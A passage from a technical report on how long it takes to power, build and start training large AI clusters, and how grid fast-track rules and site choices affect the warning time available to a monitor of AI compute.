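Each published figure measures something slightly different. *A Framework for Streamlining Large Load Interconnection* (Powell, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites a veteran developer's account to a reporter. The developer said that a few years earlier the company could get power almost anywhere in the United States within a year, but that by 2025 upgrades and connections could take five to seven years or more.

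| Wait | Place and date | Basis | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4 years | United States | Average attributed to JLL | Unclear |
| More than 4 years for 44% | 2025 | Industry survey | Quoted |
| Up to 7 years | Dominion, 2024 | Utility's warning for loads above 100 MW | Quoted maximum |
| 5 to 7 years or more | United States, 2025 | Developer's account in Powell and colleagues | Expected |
| At least 17 months after the July deadlines | Texas, 2026 | ERCOT's rules for projects in the joint study | Planned minimum |
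| Several months to several years | United States | RMI's description of the process | General range |

None of these figures comes from a sample of completed waits, which would be the most useful data for a monitor. A quote is the utility's estimate at the time, and either the utility or the customer may later fall behind. The dates customers request, such as the 2028 dates common in the Texas queue, are separate from these quotes and tend to be optimistic. The figures also can't be compared fairly across regions. Dominion's is a maximum for very large customers and ERCOT's is a minimum for projects partway through the process, so they don't show that Virginia is slower than Texas.

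Several of the sources have a financial interest in these estimates. JLL earns money from data center property, and long waits make sites that already have power more valuable. Developers want regulators to speed up connections, which gives them a reason to emphasize the worst cases. Utilities may quote a cautious date to avoid breaking a promise. Powell and colleagues point out that investor-owned utilities earn their profit on the infrastructure they build, so a utility can benefit from showing that the grid needs a lot of it. These incentives don't make the figures false, but they mean that the similar numbers don't confirm one another fully independently.

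There is a less obvious reason why average quotes probably overstate the wait for an actual cluster. Because developers apply in several places and build where they can get power soonest, the wait that matters to the monitor is close to the shortest of several quotes. Suppose a company applies at *n* sites, and each wait is equally likely to fall anywhere between *a* and *b* years, independently of the others. The average quote is (*a* + *b*)/2, but the expected shortest wait is:

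*a* + (*b* − *a*)/(*n* + 1)

With five sites and waits between two and seven years, the average quote is 4.5 years and the expected shortest wait is about 2.8 years. The gap would be smaller in practice, because a transformer shortage or a change in federal rules can delay all five sites together, and the company may prefer a slower site with cheaper land. Still, a monitor that uses the average quote for every cluster would overestimate the warning time.

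The average wait among completed projects can also be misleading. In a queue as young as the Texas one, any recent project that already has power must have been unusually fast, and the average leaves out slower projects that are still waiting. As with the completion rate, the monitor should follow all requests from one period until nearly all of them have an outcome.

Two to five years from request to first power is a reasonable working range for a large American cluster that seeks firm service, though this is a judgment from weak data. Three years seems a better central guess than the four-year figure, because developers can choose among sites and quoted times may refer to the full connection rather than first power. A monitor should use a shorter range if the studies show spare capacity, and seven years or more if the site depends on a major line that nobody has scheduled. A monitor should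 also check the range before applying it to other countries, where grid companies may study requests differently and governments may be able to move a favored project to the front.

A longer wait doesn't necessarily give the monitor a longer warning. Powell and colleagues cite a developer that was selling data center space two or three years before completion. If a developer applies six years ahead but finds an AI tenant only in the last three, the early records can show that a large data center is coming, but not that it will probably house an AI cluster.

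### Why the first block of power matters

A customer rarely needs all its requested power on the first day, and the grid may be able to supply some of it years before the rest. In Texas, the customer uses its load commissioning plan to propose a schedule of increases. The studies show how much load the grid can serve by the requested date, and the utility makes the remaining increases conditional on particular upgrades. The customer has to stay within the limit for each step. After an upgrade enters service, ERCOT has to approve the next increase in writing.

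For an estimate of warning time, the date that matters is when the site can draw enough power for the training run:

power date = the first date on which (megawatts available ≥ megawatts the run needs)

A hypothetical 500 MW project might receive 100 MW in month 24, a total of 250 MW in month 36 and the full 500 MW in month 60. A run that needs 80 MW, including cooling, could start in month 24 if the chips are ready. A 200 MW run would have to wait until month 36, and only a run that needs more than 250 MW would have to wait until month 60. A monitor that used the date of full connection for the 80 MW run would overestimate the warning by three years.

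Gaps of this length are realistic. In August 2026, ERCOT had 17 large loads, mostly data centers, that had passed every stage except final approval and were due to come online later that year. Their combined peak was about 6.6 GW, an average of 388 MW per site, and Utility Dive reported that they would take about five years to reach it. If each site grew in five equal annual steps, the first step would average about 78 MW, enough to run about 60,000 H100s before allowing for cooling. The actual steps will be less even, and some of the 17 may be cryptocurrency mines or factories.

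A quoted wait can refer to the first block of power or to the full connection, so a monitor should find out which before using it. If it can't, it should treat the quote as the latest likely date for first power. The size of the first block matters as much as its date, because a few megawatts for construction equipment and testing would not support a large run. A monitor with access to the commissioning plan can read both there. It can also use ERCOT's written approvals to follow the site's growth after energization, which would help it anticipate a larger second run even if it missed the first.

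## Estimating the time to build a cluster and start training

A site with grid power also needs a finished building and working chips before it can train anything. How long that takes depends mostly on what is there when the company starts. On bare land, the fastest large American projects have needed about 16 months to get their first chips running. A company that converts an existing building can do it in four to eight months. If it already has a finished hall with power and cooling, it may need only one to three months after the chips arrive. A monitor that mistakes one kind of site for another can misjudge when training will start by more than a year.

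### The stages of a build

| Stage | What happens | Rough duration |
|---|---|---|
| Site work | Crews clear and level the land and pour foundations | 2 to 7 months |
| Building shell | Crews put up the frame, walls and roof | 4 to 12 months |
| Cooling and electrical fit-out | Crews install chillers, pipes, transformers and backup generators | 4 to 8 months |
| Racks and networking | Technicians install the chips and cable them together | 1 to 3 months for about 50,000 chips |
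| Testing | Engineers find and replace faulty parts | Days to weeks, mostly alongside installation |
| First large training run | The developer starts the job | At once, or months later if it uses the chips for something else first |

These ranges are judgments from a small number of cases, nearly all of them American, and the stages overlap.

Sources date the start of construction differently, which changes the estimated build time. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, the record of an Amazon campus in Indiana that Anthropic uses, dates the first land clearing to February 2024. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) puts the start of construction seven months later, in September. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* counts 12 months from vertical construction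 to operation for the first two buildings, the fastest time the research firm had measured. But Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* shows that crews began clearing the land almost four months before vertical construction. Counted from then, the first building took 16 months.

Large AI developers can put up a data center's shell quickly. Crews started the third and fourth buildings at Abilene in March 2025, and one had a roof by late September. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives 18 to 24 months for a shell in most US markets, so a monitor who applied that figure to a well-funded AI project could expect the building a year too late. To build even faster, Meta has put some of its clusters in weatherproof tents. At one site, the first structures appeared eight weeks after land clearing, according to SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026).

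The cooling and electrical work often takes longer than the shell. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes a New Jersey site where the developer planned to deliver the first 50 MW in four months, using prefabricated parts. The shell went up very fast, but suppliers delivered equipment late and the chillers took months to install. Half of the capacity was ready in about October 2025 and the rest in January or February 2026, so the job took 10 or 11 months. Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider that very fast for the industry.

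SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring of construction sites, examined 138 American projects due in 2025 and found that the median build had become five months shorter. Big campuses finished at least as quickly as smaller sites, so size alone is no reason to estimate a longer build. Build times still vary widely. In SynMax's *The megawatt is the bottleneck*, the scale for build times extends past 1,440 days, nearly four years, and knowing that a first structure has appeared reduces the standard deviation of the remaining time by only 15%.

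Using an existing building removes the site work and the shell from the schedule. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes an xAI site in Memphis where crews began clearing land beside an existing building in February 2025. Less than eight months later, in October, about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips were running there. The company's first Memphis cluster reportedly took 122 days. Conversions also show less in satellite images because they add no new foundations or roofs. The rows of chillers at Colossus 2 were a clear sign, but Epoch AI saw 121 of them in place only six weeks before it believes the chips were running.

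### How Epoch AI dates a site

Epoch AI's database is the best public source of build times. In early December 2026 it covered 99 data centers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that these hold 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% confidence interval 30% to 79%). Epoch AI adds a planned site only if construction has started and the site has a significant chance of completion. The build times therefore describe projects that went ahead, and a monitor can't use them to estimate how many requests lead to a data center.

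For the largest American sites, Epoch AI looks for three dates:

- **Construction start** is the first visible land clearing or building work, which analysts confirm from satellite images or local permits.
- **First operation** is the first sign that the site is drawing power or running. Analysts infer it from documents, or from images of a finished building with its cooling and power equipment in place.
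- **1 GW** is the earliest point at which the whole site, including its cooling, can draw a gigawatt.

Free satellite images arrive about every three days and are sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Analysts need high-resolution images to count the fans on a chiller, but they have to buy these images, which may be months apart. Air-quality permits list backup generators, and building permits sometimes give an expected completion date. Company statements can settle a doubtful case, though some companies call a site operational when the power is on and others when the chips are running.

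Satellite images don't show racks being installed, so Epoch AI assumes as a rule of thumb that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete. This allows time for interior work, rack installation and networking. If the cooling or power equipment still isn't in place by then, Epoch AI postpones the estimated start date until it is.

Recent buildings have usually taken longer than 150 days to go from having a roof to operating. At New Carlisle, one building had a roof in May 2025 and was operating by late December, more than seven months later. Another took about six months. An Abilene building that had a roof by late September 2025 started operating about eight months later, in about May 2026. For New Carlisle's two newest buildings, Epoch AI added four months to its usual five because crews hadn't finished the cooling units. A reasonable forecast would use 150 days for the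 earliest plausible date and about seven months for the central estimate.

Even these gaps are partly estimates, because Epoch AI dated some of the New Carlisle buildings by assuming they would take as long as their neighbors. Those buildings therefore don't test the method independently. A better test came in April 2026, when Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, revealed that only 200 MW was operating there. Epoch AI had thought that two more buildings started on April 1, but moved them to late May, according to its *Changelog*. The images had made the site look ready almost two months too soon.

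Infrared video can narrow the error, though few sites are observed this closely. In August 2026, drone footage of six Meta tents in Ohio showed warm roof vents on four. The adjacent power plant was running at about 69% of its capacity, close to the 67% that four of six tents would need.

Epoch AI's power estimates have larger errors than its date estimates. It usually estimates how much heat the visible cooling equipment can remove, converts that into power for the computers, and multiplies by 1.2 or 1.4 to include the rest of the site. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the cooling figure could be off by a factor of two in either direction. Where Epoch AI could check its power estimates against another figure, they were between 77% and 118% of that figure. It expects 80% of its estimates to be correct to within a factor of 1.4. The method doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings,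 which have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

A cluster's chip type is harder to determine than its power. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* cut the estimated computing capacity of a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, by 45% while changing its power estimate by only 1%.

### Checking the one-gigawatt projections

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW. The range relied on projections, because none of the five sites Epoch AI expected to pass 1 GW in 2026 had reached that level by publication that November. The one-year minimum came from xAI's own plan for Colossus 2. Readers can check these projections against the later site records after converting computer power into total power with Epoch AI's standard multipliers.

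| Site | 1 GW date projected in November 2025 | 1 GW date from the later records | Time from land clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | 25 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 16 months, with an existing building |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 | 29 months |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | About mid-2027, still a projection | More than 5 years |
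| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026, borderline | Below 1 GW, with no further growth projected | Not applicable |

All five projections were too optimistic. Three sites reached 1 GW two to four months late, although the Abilene date is still Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* now implies a delay of more than a year, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* lists a final size of 636 MW for the computers, which comes to less than 1 GW with either multiplier. The three sites that reached 1 GW took about 1.3 to 2.4 years. Prometheus extends the upper end because crews cleared its first plots in April 2022, when Meta may not have been planning a giant AI cluster.

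Developers' schedules slip more. SynMax counted nearly 600 projects, totaling over 30 GW, whose developers had said they would open in 2026. By April it expected only about 200 of them, totaling 10 GW, to open that year. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40 percent of AI data center* (2026) reported on satellite evidence of possible delays at large sites, which the companies denied. Knuhtsen and colleagues, whose firm sells forecasts, object that most of the supposedly late capacity had only ever been announced. Their forecast for the data centers that big cloud companies build for themselves had moved by only about 1% in six months. These findings are compatible because announced dates are poor evidence of when a project will open, but the opening date is much more predictable once equipment is on order and the building is going up.

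For warning time, the date a site starts operating matters more than the date it reaches 1 GW, just as the first block of power matters more than the full connection. The three sites that reached 1 GW had started operating eight to 13 months earlier, each with the equivalent of 127,000 to 300,000 H100s, more than the about 100,000 at the leading data centers of mid-2024.

From land clearing to first operation, New Carlisle and Abilene each took about 16 months and Fairwater Atlanta took 30. For a new site, 16 to 30 months is therefore a better range. Oracle's plans for later campuses fit it fairly well. According to Oracle's *From the Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), the company contracted for four of these campuses between August and October 2025 and expects to start delivering capacity to customers 16 to 27 months after signing. Knuhtsen and colleagues say the whole project, from buying the land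 to delivering the data center, can take more than four years.

### From rack delivery to a training run

Companies rarely publish the time from rack delivery to a working training job. For the 2024 generation of chips, the best-known figure is from Nvidia, which said xAI's first Memphis cluster started training 19 days after the first rack arrived. For the GB200, the clearest case is Abilene, where Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025 and the first phase was live on September 30. Epoch AI thinks three months was enough to get about 50,000 chips working in the first building. At 72 chips per rack, that is almost 700 racks, or nearly eight a day.

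These figures don't show that newer chips take longer to install, because the 19 days ended when some chips began training, while the three months ended when a whole building was running. Deliveries to Abilene continued at about the same pace. Converge Digest's *Oracle delivers big AI numbers but with escalating capex and guidance pressure* reports more than 96,000 GB200s there roughly six months after the first racks arrived.

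Installation has since become much faster. Oracle's *From the Q3 Earnings Call* (2026) reported in March that the time from rack delivery to revenue had fallen by 60% in several months. In July, Microsoft (2026) said it had cut the time from a chip's arrival to its entry into service ("dock-to-live" time) by nearly 50% over the past year in its largest regions. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* reports a further cut of about 20% for GB300s, a newer Nvidia chip, in the following quarter. These figures are all percentages, but if the Abilene figure of three months was typical in mid-2025, a 60% cut would leave about five weeks.

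Liquid cooling is one thing that slows the work. A GB200 rack uses over 100 kW, about ten times as much as an ordinary data center rack, and air can't carry that much heat away. Instead, coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water, which carries it to equipment outdoors. Technicians therefore have to connect and test pipes as well as power and data cables. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a Texas developer that blamed some of its delay on redesigning its infrastructure for the GB200. Even after opening, Abilene went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of faults in its power and cooling equipment, according to reporting that Cleanview cites.

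The network also causes delays, because the chips exchange results throughout a run and one bad cable or slow connection can hold up thousands of working chips. Engineers usually test small groups of racks before joining them into larger ones. Chips and memory also fail. If each chip failed once in ten years on average, a cluster of 50,000 would lose about 14 a day. The software therefore has to save the run's progress often and restart it without the broken parts, and engineers may not discover all the software's faults until they run it at full scale.

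These problems probably reduce a new cluster's useful work in its first weeks more than they delay the start of training. A developer in a hurry can start training on the racks that work and add others later, so a monitor should assume that a large run starts as soon as enough chips can work together.

### Whether chips or power came last

A company can start training within weeks of finishing a hall only if it has already ordered its chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year. Meta, for example, needed six months to add 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100s to one cluster. A company that ordered its chips only after finishing the hall would need seven to nine months in total to start training. But most companies can order during construction, in which case the purchase adds nothing to the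 schedule. A monitor is unlikely to see the order, so it should assume the company placed it in time.

Large cloud companies complained of shortages throughout 2025 and 2026. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported in October that Microsoft no longer expected its supply constraints to ease in the year to June 2026, and Oracle said in March 2026 that demand for AI infrastructure still exceeded supply. These shortages of capacity could have come from a lack of chips, buildings or power. Converge Digest reported in June 2026 that Oracle was paying more for memory and storage. But Oracle had delivered 90% of the capacity due in its previous reported quarter on time or early, which would have been difficult if it couldn't get chips.

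Evidence from individual sites points more clearly to power and buildings as the causes of delay. At the end of August 2026, Meta had two groups of six data center tents in Ohio that looked complete but could not operate until their gas plants were ready. Epoch AI expected one group to start in November 2026 and the other in mid-2028. Lovely cites an industry report that calls power delivery, not construction, the bottleneck. In Texas, by contrast, Oracle said in June 2026 that one campus already had 115 MW available, more than a month early, but it didn't plan to deliver any capacity to the customer there until 2027. Satellite images from April had shown only one of six cleared plots under development, so construction was behind the power supply at that site.

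On balance, chips were rarely the last thing to be in place at large American sites in 2025 and 2026. Power came last at some sites and the building or its cooling at others, but too few cases are well documented to say which was more common. The order could easily be different in China, where American export controls restrict the supply of advanced chips.

When a finished hall is waiting for grid power, the company can install and cable its racks in advance, and do some of the testing if it has temporary power. Training could then begin within days or weeks of grid power arriving. A monitor should add the full one to three months for installation only if it has evidence that the racks haven't arrived. It will rarely have such evidence, because a full hall looks the same from above as an empty one.

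## Adjusting for fast-track and conditional connections

Fast-track arrangements get a data center power sooner. Some speed up the engineering studies, while others let the site use the grid before the utility has finished reinforcing it. A monitor can't simply subtract the advertised time saving from its warning time, because the building may not be ready any sooner and the record of the project may also appear earlier. In early December 2026, the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in 17 states from northern Texas to Montana, had the most complete American rules for these arrangements. PJM's plan would affect more data centers but was still a proposal.

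### What earlier power is worth

The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW US data center more than $500 million over its life, which is over $40 million a month, or about $1.4 million a day. As in Texas, fees and deposits are small by comparison. Under SPP's rules, a company applying to connect a 100 MW data center and a 125 MW power plant to supply it would pay about $1.6 million, mostly in deposits.

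On this estimate, a company also has good reason to accept a connection that the grid operator can interrupt. Suppose conditional service starts a year before firm service and the operator cuts it for 5% of that year. If the year's value is spread evenly over its hours, the company loses about $25 million of the $500 million. The real loss could be larger because an interruption can idle the chips for longer than the cut lasts, although a training run can restart from its last saved point. A monitor should assume that a developer will take the fastest connection it qualifies for, even one with awkward conditions.

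### Which stage each arrangement shortens

A faster study lets the customer sign the connection agreement earlier. Construction can then start sooner, but takes as long as before.

A joint study of a data center and its power plant can also reduce the number of grid upgrades required. Kahrl and Frick give the example of a 20 MW load with 10 MW of solar panels and batteries. A utility might study the load at its maximum draw from the grid while the grid operator, on a different schedule, studies the generation at its maximum export. The two studies could then lead to upgrades that the combined site doesn't need. A joint study could use the site's net demand, provided the customer commits to staying within that limit when its generation fails.

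Conditional service lets a data center start using spare capacity on the existing grid before the utility finishes the network upgrades. The data center still needs its own substation and line. In return for the earlier start, the operator can cut its supply when the grid is short of capacity. Conditional service can save the most time of any arrangement, because major transmission lines are often the slowest part of a connection.

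A customer that builds its own substation can save time on the connection itself, especially if it already has transformers or can hire crews sooner than the utility can. Doing so saves no time if a distant transmission line is holding up the project.

Depending on the place, priority for customers who bring generation may mean a quicker study or an exemption from cuts that apply to other large loads. Paying for upgrades in advance can also lead to a faster connection. Kahrl and Frick cite Rule 30 of Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, as an example. Early payment may avoid a delay over who bears the cost, but manufacturers still have to make the equipment.

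Kahrl and Frick also describe a possible service that would be harder to monitor. A site with a 50 MW connection could add 10 MW of computers and use its own generation, batteries and scheduling to keep its draw from the grid at 50 MW. They knew of no such service for large loads in June 2026.

### SPP's rules for high-impact large loads

SPP told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) that large customers frequently request service only months before they intend to start operating. Annual requests to SPP from loads above 100 MW peaked at nearly 11 GW in 2022 and fell to about 6 GW in 2024. SPP thought the decline might be partly because it couldn't study requests quickly enough. It therefore proposed a separate process for what it calls high-impact large loads, which FERC accepted on January 14, 2026, in its *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions, Subject to Condition* (2026).

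SPP's process covers new loads of at least 50 MW on lines above 69 kilovolts, and at least 10 MW on lower-voltage lines. Existing loads are exempt unless they grow by that much. By the conversion used earlier, 50 MW would run about 39,000 H100s, not counting power for cooling, and 10 MW would run about 8,000. The process therefore covers clusters too small for the large-load process in Texas.

A customer has 30 days to return the study agreement with a $10,000 fee and a $100,000 deposit. SPP then has 90 days to finish its main study, though it can take longer if it gives a new estimated completion date. If the study finds weaknesses in the grid, SPP also requires a detailed simulation of fast electrical disturbances and a further $200,000 deposit. The local transmission owner can ask for its own study as well.

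A customer that brings a power plant can use a second process, also with a 90-day study. The plant has to be close to the data center, normally no more than two substations away, and SPP limits its size to roughly what the load needs plus a reserve. The steps have these limits:

| Step | Limit |
|---|---|
| SPP checks the application | 15 days |
| Customer corrects any errors | 10 business days |
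| SPP studies the plant's effect on the grid | 90 days |
| The parties negotiate an agreement | 45 days, unless they agree otherwise |
| SPP sends the final version | 10 business days |
| Customer signs, or asks SPP to file it unsigned with FERC | 10 business days |

These add up to about 192 days, plus another 90 if another project withdraws and SPP has to repeat the study. Even on schedule, then, the "90-day" process can take six to nine months to produce an agreement for the plant, and the customer still has to build it. SPP allows up to five years from the study agreement to the start of commercial operation.

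The January approval left out two parts of SPP's original plan. According to Kahrl and Frick, one would have let a customer use the fast process for a plant outside the data center's local area, and the other would have offered conditional service for the data center itself. Without conditional service, a customer could get a quick study and still wait for transmission service, because the new plant agreement gives no right to deliver power to anyone. The customer has to arrange delivery separately, perhaps with short-term or interruptible service at first.

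FERC approved SPP's conditional service on June 5, 2026. Utility Dive reported that SPP can now supply large loads from available transmission capacity for up to seven years while they wait for upgrades or new generation. SPP may cut them off when the grid is constrained or in an emergency. Certrec, a vendor to the power industry, reports in *FERC Approves SPP Non-Firm, Large-Load Transmission Service* that these customers rank below ordinary customers and all firm service in priority, and that SPP had asked for the service to take effect on July 1.

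SPP first proposed giving data centers five years to move to firm service, but the approved version allows seven. The power plant's agreement ends automatically five years after the plant starts operating, and to stay connected, its owner has to go through SPP's normal generator process. Neither limit delays a first training run, which could finish years before the limit expires. But the customer must eventually file for permanent service, which gives the monitor another record of a site it may have missed.

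TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, also offers large customers conditional contracts that guarantee transmission for at least 85% of the hours in a year. It can restrict the customer for the remaining 15%, or about 1,300 hours. In 2025 TenneT put the capacity available for flexible contracts outside peak hours at about 9 GW. These figures don't show how many months sooner a customer could connect, which depends on how long it would otherwise have waited for firm service.

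### The June 2026 orders and PJM's two plans

On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to defend their rules for large loads or propose new ones within 60 days. The six are PJM, MISO, SPP and the operators for California, New England and New York. ERCOT is not among them, so the Texas joint study is a separate reform. The orders listed five subjects for the operators to address:

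- faster applications and studies for transmission service
- protection against shifting costs to other customers, and openness about transmission costs
- data centers that share a site with a power plant
- new services for large loads that can reduce their demand
- a process for studying power plants that serve nearby large loads

The operators also had 30 days to report how they would secure enough generation. But Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out that the orders did not change any operator's tariff, so a monitor that shortened its estimates on June 18 would have done so too early. FERC also told the operators to give customers time to complete agreements that were nearly finished, so some projects may keep their older terms even after new rules take effect.

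On October 9, FERC rejected most of PJM's first reform plan, which would have created an interim service and given better terms to large loads that brought new generation. FERC found that PJM's rules for cutting off loads without matching generation intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

The rejection leaves open a separate case about data centers that share a site with a power plant. In December 2025, FERC told PJM to offer these customers three new kinds of transmission service (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions*, 2026). One is an interruptible service that lasts until the network upgrades are complete. The other two let a customer contract for a set amount of grid power, either firm or interruptible. Under PJM's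 older rules, a large data center that wanted full service would probably have had to wait for every necessary upgrade, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. FERC required further changes to PJM's rules in June 2026.

On November 16, PJM filed a broader plan, Fast Energization, to study new generation and large loads together and cut the projected study time from two years to one (PJM, 2026). Developers would get early results from a quick initial screening, then have to meet stricter financial and readiness tests to continue. PJM asked FERC to rule within 120 days, or by about mid-March 2027. A one-year study that started right after that ruling would finish in spring 2028, so the plan can do little for data centers due to open before then.

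Customers doubt that the combined process will save a year. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told PJM's board in October that it might cause longer delays, according to press reports collected in *PJM plan would cut grid connection study time in half* (Miller, 2026). Miller (2026), transmission policy director of a group representing corporate energy buyers, also argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that the plan would slow both new generation and customer connections. Both groups represent companies that would have to use the process, so they have reason to object to its stricter tests as well as to any delay. But tying many projects to one schedule carries a real risk, because a customer who has to wait a year to enter the study would lose the year it saves. When a 750 MW power project in Virginia lost its place in PJM's existing generator cycle, its developer,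 Oklo, said that missing the cycle would delay it by at least 18 months, according to *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project* (Howland, 2026).

Other operators filed proposals at about the same time. Patel (2026), in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, counts five operators with tariff changes. Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, reports that the filings other than PJM's focused on flexible demand, rules for customers who bring their own capacity, and cost transparency.

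| Arrangement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| SPP's 90-day studies for large loads and nearby plants | In force since January 15, 2026 |
| SPP's conditional service | Approved June 5, 2026 |
| PJM's services for data centers that share a site with a plant | Ordered by FERC in December 2025; further changes required in June 2026 |
| PJM's first plan for large loads | Mostly rejected October 9, 2026 |
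| PJM's one-year joint study | Proposed November 16, 2026 |
| Other operators' November filings | Proposed |

### How many months each arrangement saves

Only PJM has published a before-and-after figure, and it covers the study rather than the total time to power. The other ranges below are judgments. The SPP range assumes that an ordinary study takes six to 12 months. The range for conditional service assumes that the customer's connection takes one to two years after the agreement and that major network upgrades take two to five years.

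| Arrangement | Months saved before first power | Records for a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| SPP's faster load study | 3 to 9 | More, because SPP studies smaller loads and uses a standard application |
| PJM's joint study, if approved | 0 to 12 | More, because one process covers the load and the plant |
| Conditional service | 12 to 36 if network upgrades would finish last, otherwise about 0 | Similar at first; fewer if the customer never needs upgrades |
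| Customer-built substation | 0 to 6 | Similar, with more equipment visible on site |
| Priority for bringing generation | 0 to 12, or a net delay if the plant is late | More, because a power plant needs its own permits and grid application |
| Paying for upgrades in advance | 0 to 6 | Possibly fewer, if regulators have less to decide about costs |

A monitor shouldn't add these ranges together without checking which construction job finishes last. If network upgrades would take four years and the customer's substation two, building the substation six months faster doesn't let the site start any sooner. If conditional service lets the site start without the upgrades, the substation becomes the slowest job, and building it six months faster moves the start date up by six months.

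The effect on records depends mostly on what the customer must disclose. To use SPP's process for nearby plants, the customer must show site control, name its connection point and post $8,000 for each megawatt the plant can send to the grid. It also needs evidence of progress, which can be a signed contract, a place in a state resource plan or an application for a land-use permit. Resource plans and permit applications are often public. A concurring statement in FERC's *Docket No. ER26-247-000* lists the identification of new large loads as one benefit of SPP's rules.

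Like the Texas conditions, these requirements screen out some speculative requests, so a monitor can take an application seriously sooner. After the site opens, SPP's rules require the customer's representative in its power market to supply hourly demand forecasts and real-time readings. A monitor with treaty access could use these to see when a cluster starts running, but they come too late to give advance warning.

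Most of this information goes to SPP, and a faster study doesn't make it public. MISO has proposed a public "transparency dashboard" for large-load projects, but its usefulness to a monitor will depend on whether it lists individual sites or, like ERCOT, gives only totals.

Permanent interruptible service could remove some of the best public evidence of an individual site. If a customer accepts power cuts indefinitely, the utility may not need to build network upgrades for it, and no planning document would then describe them. Kahrl and Frick discuss an "as available" service in which planners would leave the load out of the forecasts they use to decide what to build. That idea was still exploratory for large loads in June 2026.

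### Whether fast tracks erase the warning

The worry is that if a two-year study becomes a 90-day one, most of the warning disappears. This would be true if the study were most of the wait and the monitor read the application on the day the customer filed it. Usually neither holds. The change in warning time is:

months of warning lost = months by which training starts earlier − months by which detection happens earlier

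A hypothetical project shows why the two kinds of fast track have different effects. The customer applies in month 0, the study and agreement take 24 months, and the network upgrades take another 24. The building and chips are ready when power arrives. A monitor with treaty access recognizes the project in month 1, while a public-records monitor recognizes it two months after the agreement, when a planning paper appears. A faster study cuts the time to reach an agreement from 24 months to 12. Conditional service lets the site open 12 months after the agreement instead of 24.

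| Case | Power arrives | Warning with treaty access | Warning from public records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary connection | Month 48 | 47 months | 22 months |
| Faster study | Month 36 | 35 months | 22 months |
| Conditional service | Month 36 | 35 months | 10 months |
| Both | Month 24 | 23 months | 10 months |

The faster study doesn't reduce the warning for a monitor that relies on public records, because the planning paper appears a year earlier too. Conditional service reduces that warning by a year, because it shortens the period after the paper appears. A monitor with treaty access loses a year of warning in both cases but still has far more than the public-records monitor. Public-records monitors should therefore worry more about conditional service than about study deadlines, even though the deadlines get most of the attention.

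The example may be too pessimistic about the last case. A company starting with bare land has to begin clearing it by about month 8 to use power in month 24, since the fastest large American sites took about 16 months from clearing to first operation. Satellite images could then show the site six months before the planning paper appears. If the company starts clearing later, the building won't be ready by month 24, and the faster connection won't bring training forward by the full amount.

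Evidence from power plants also suggests that faster studies don't make equipment arrive sooner. *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for 'shovel-ready' power projects* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM's fast track for plants of at least 250 MW still allows them three years to come online, although they are supposed to be ready to build. In another PJM fast track, a shortage of gas turbines led the developer of a $2 billion plant to ask for changes to its project (Howland, 2026, *PJM opposes waiver for $2B gas-fired plant in fast-track interconnection review*). A data center that depends on such a plant for firm service could get its study results years before its full supply. PJM says that neither generation nor transmission is being completed fast enough, and that study speed is the part its planners can influence.

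Grid operators may not meet even the promised study times. In June 2026, the industry group Advanced Energy United saw significant progress on reforming generator connections but no evidence yet that operators were processing requests faster (Howland, *Grid operators making 'significant progress' on generator interconnection reform*, 2026). Large-load reforms are newer, so a monitor should treat each official deadline as the earliest plausible date until completed projects show otherwise.

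The worry is justified for one kind of site, an existing building near a substation with spare capacity. Suppose a company in SPP's region applies in month 0, gets its study results in month 4 and starts conditional service in month 6. Building conversions have taken four to eight months, so if the company starts work when it applies, training could begin between months 6 and 8. A monitor that reads the application in month 1 would have five to seven months of warning. A monitor that relies on public records might have none, because the building would already exist and the utility wouldn't need to propose any major equipment. Monitors should therefore keep a list of large empty industrial buildings with strong grid connections and check them for new cooling equipment without waiting for a planning paper.

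## Adjusting for power obtained without a new grid connection

A company can avoid waiting for the utility by building generators at its data center. It can also install AI chips at a site that already has a large connection, such as a former factory, a cryptocurrency mine or an older data center. Both are ordinary commercial choices, and they make the grid request a less reliable guide to when training will start. The date in the request may be years too late, or the company may file the request after training has begun, and some companies will never file one.

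### Bridge power and permanent power

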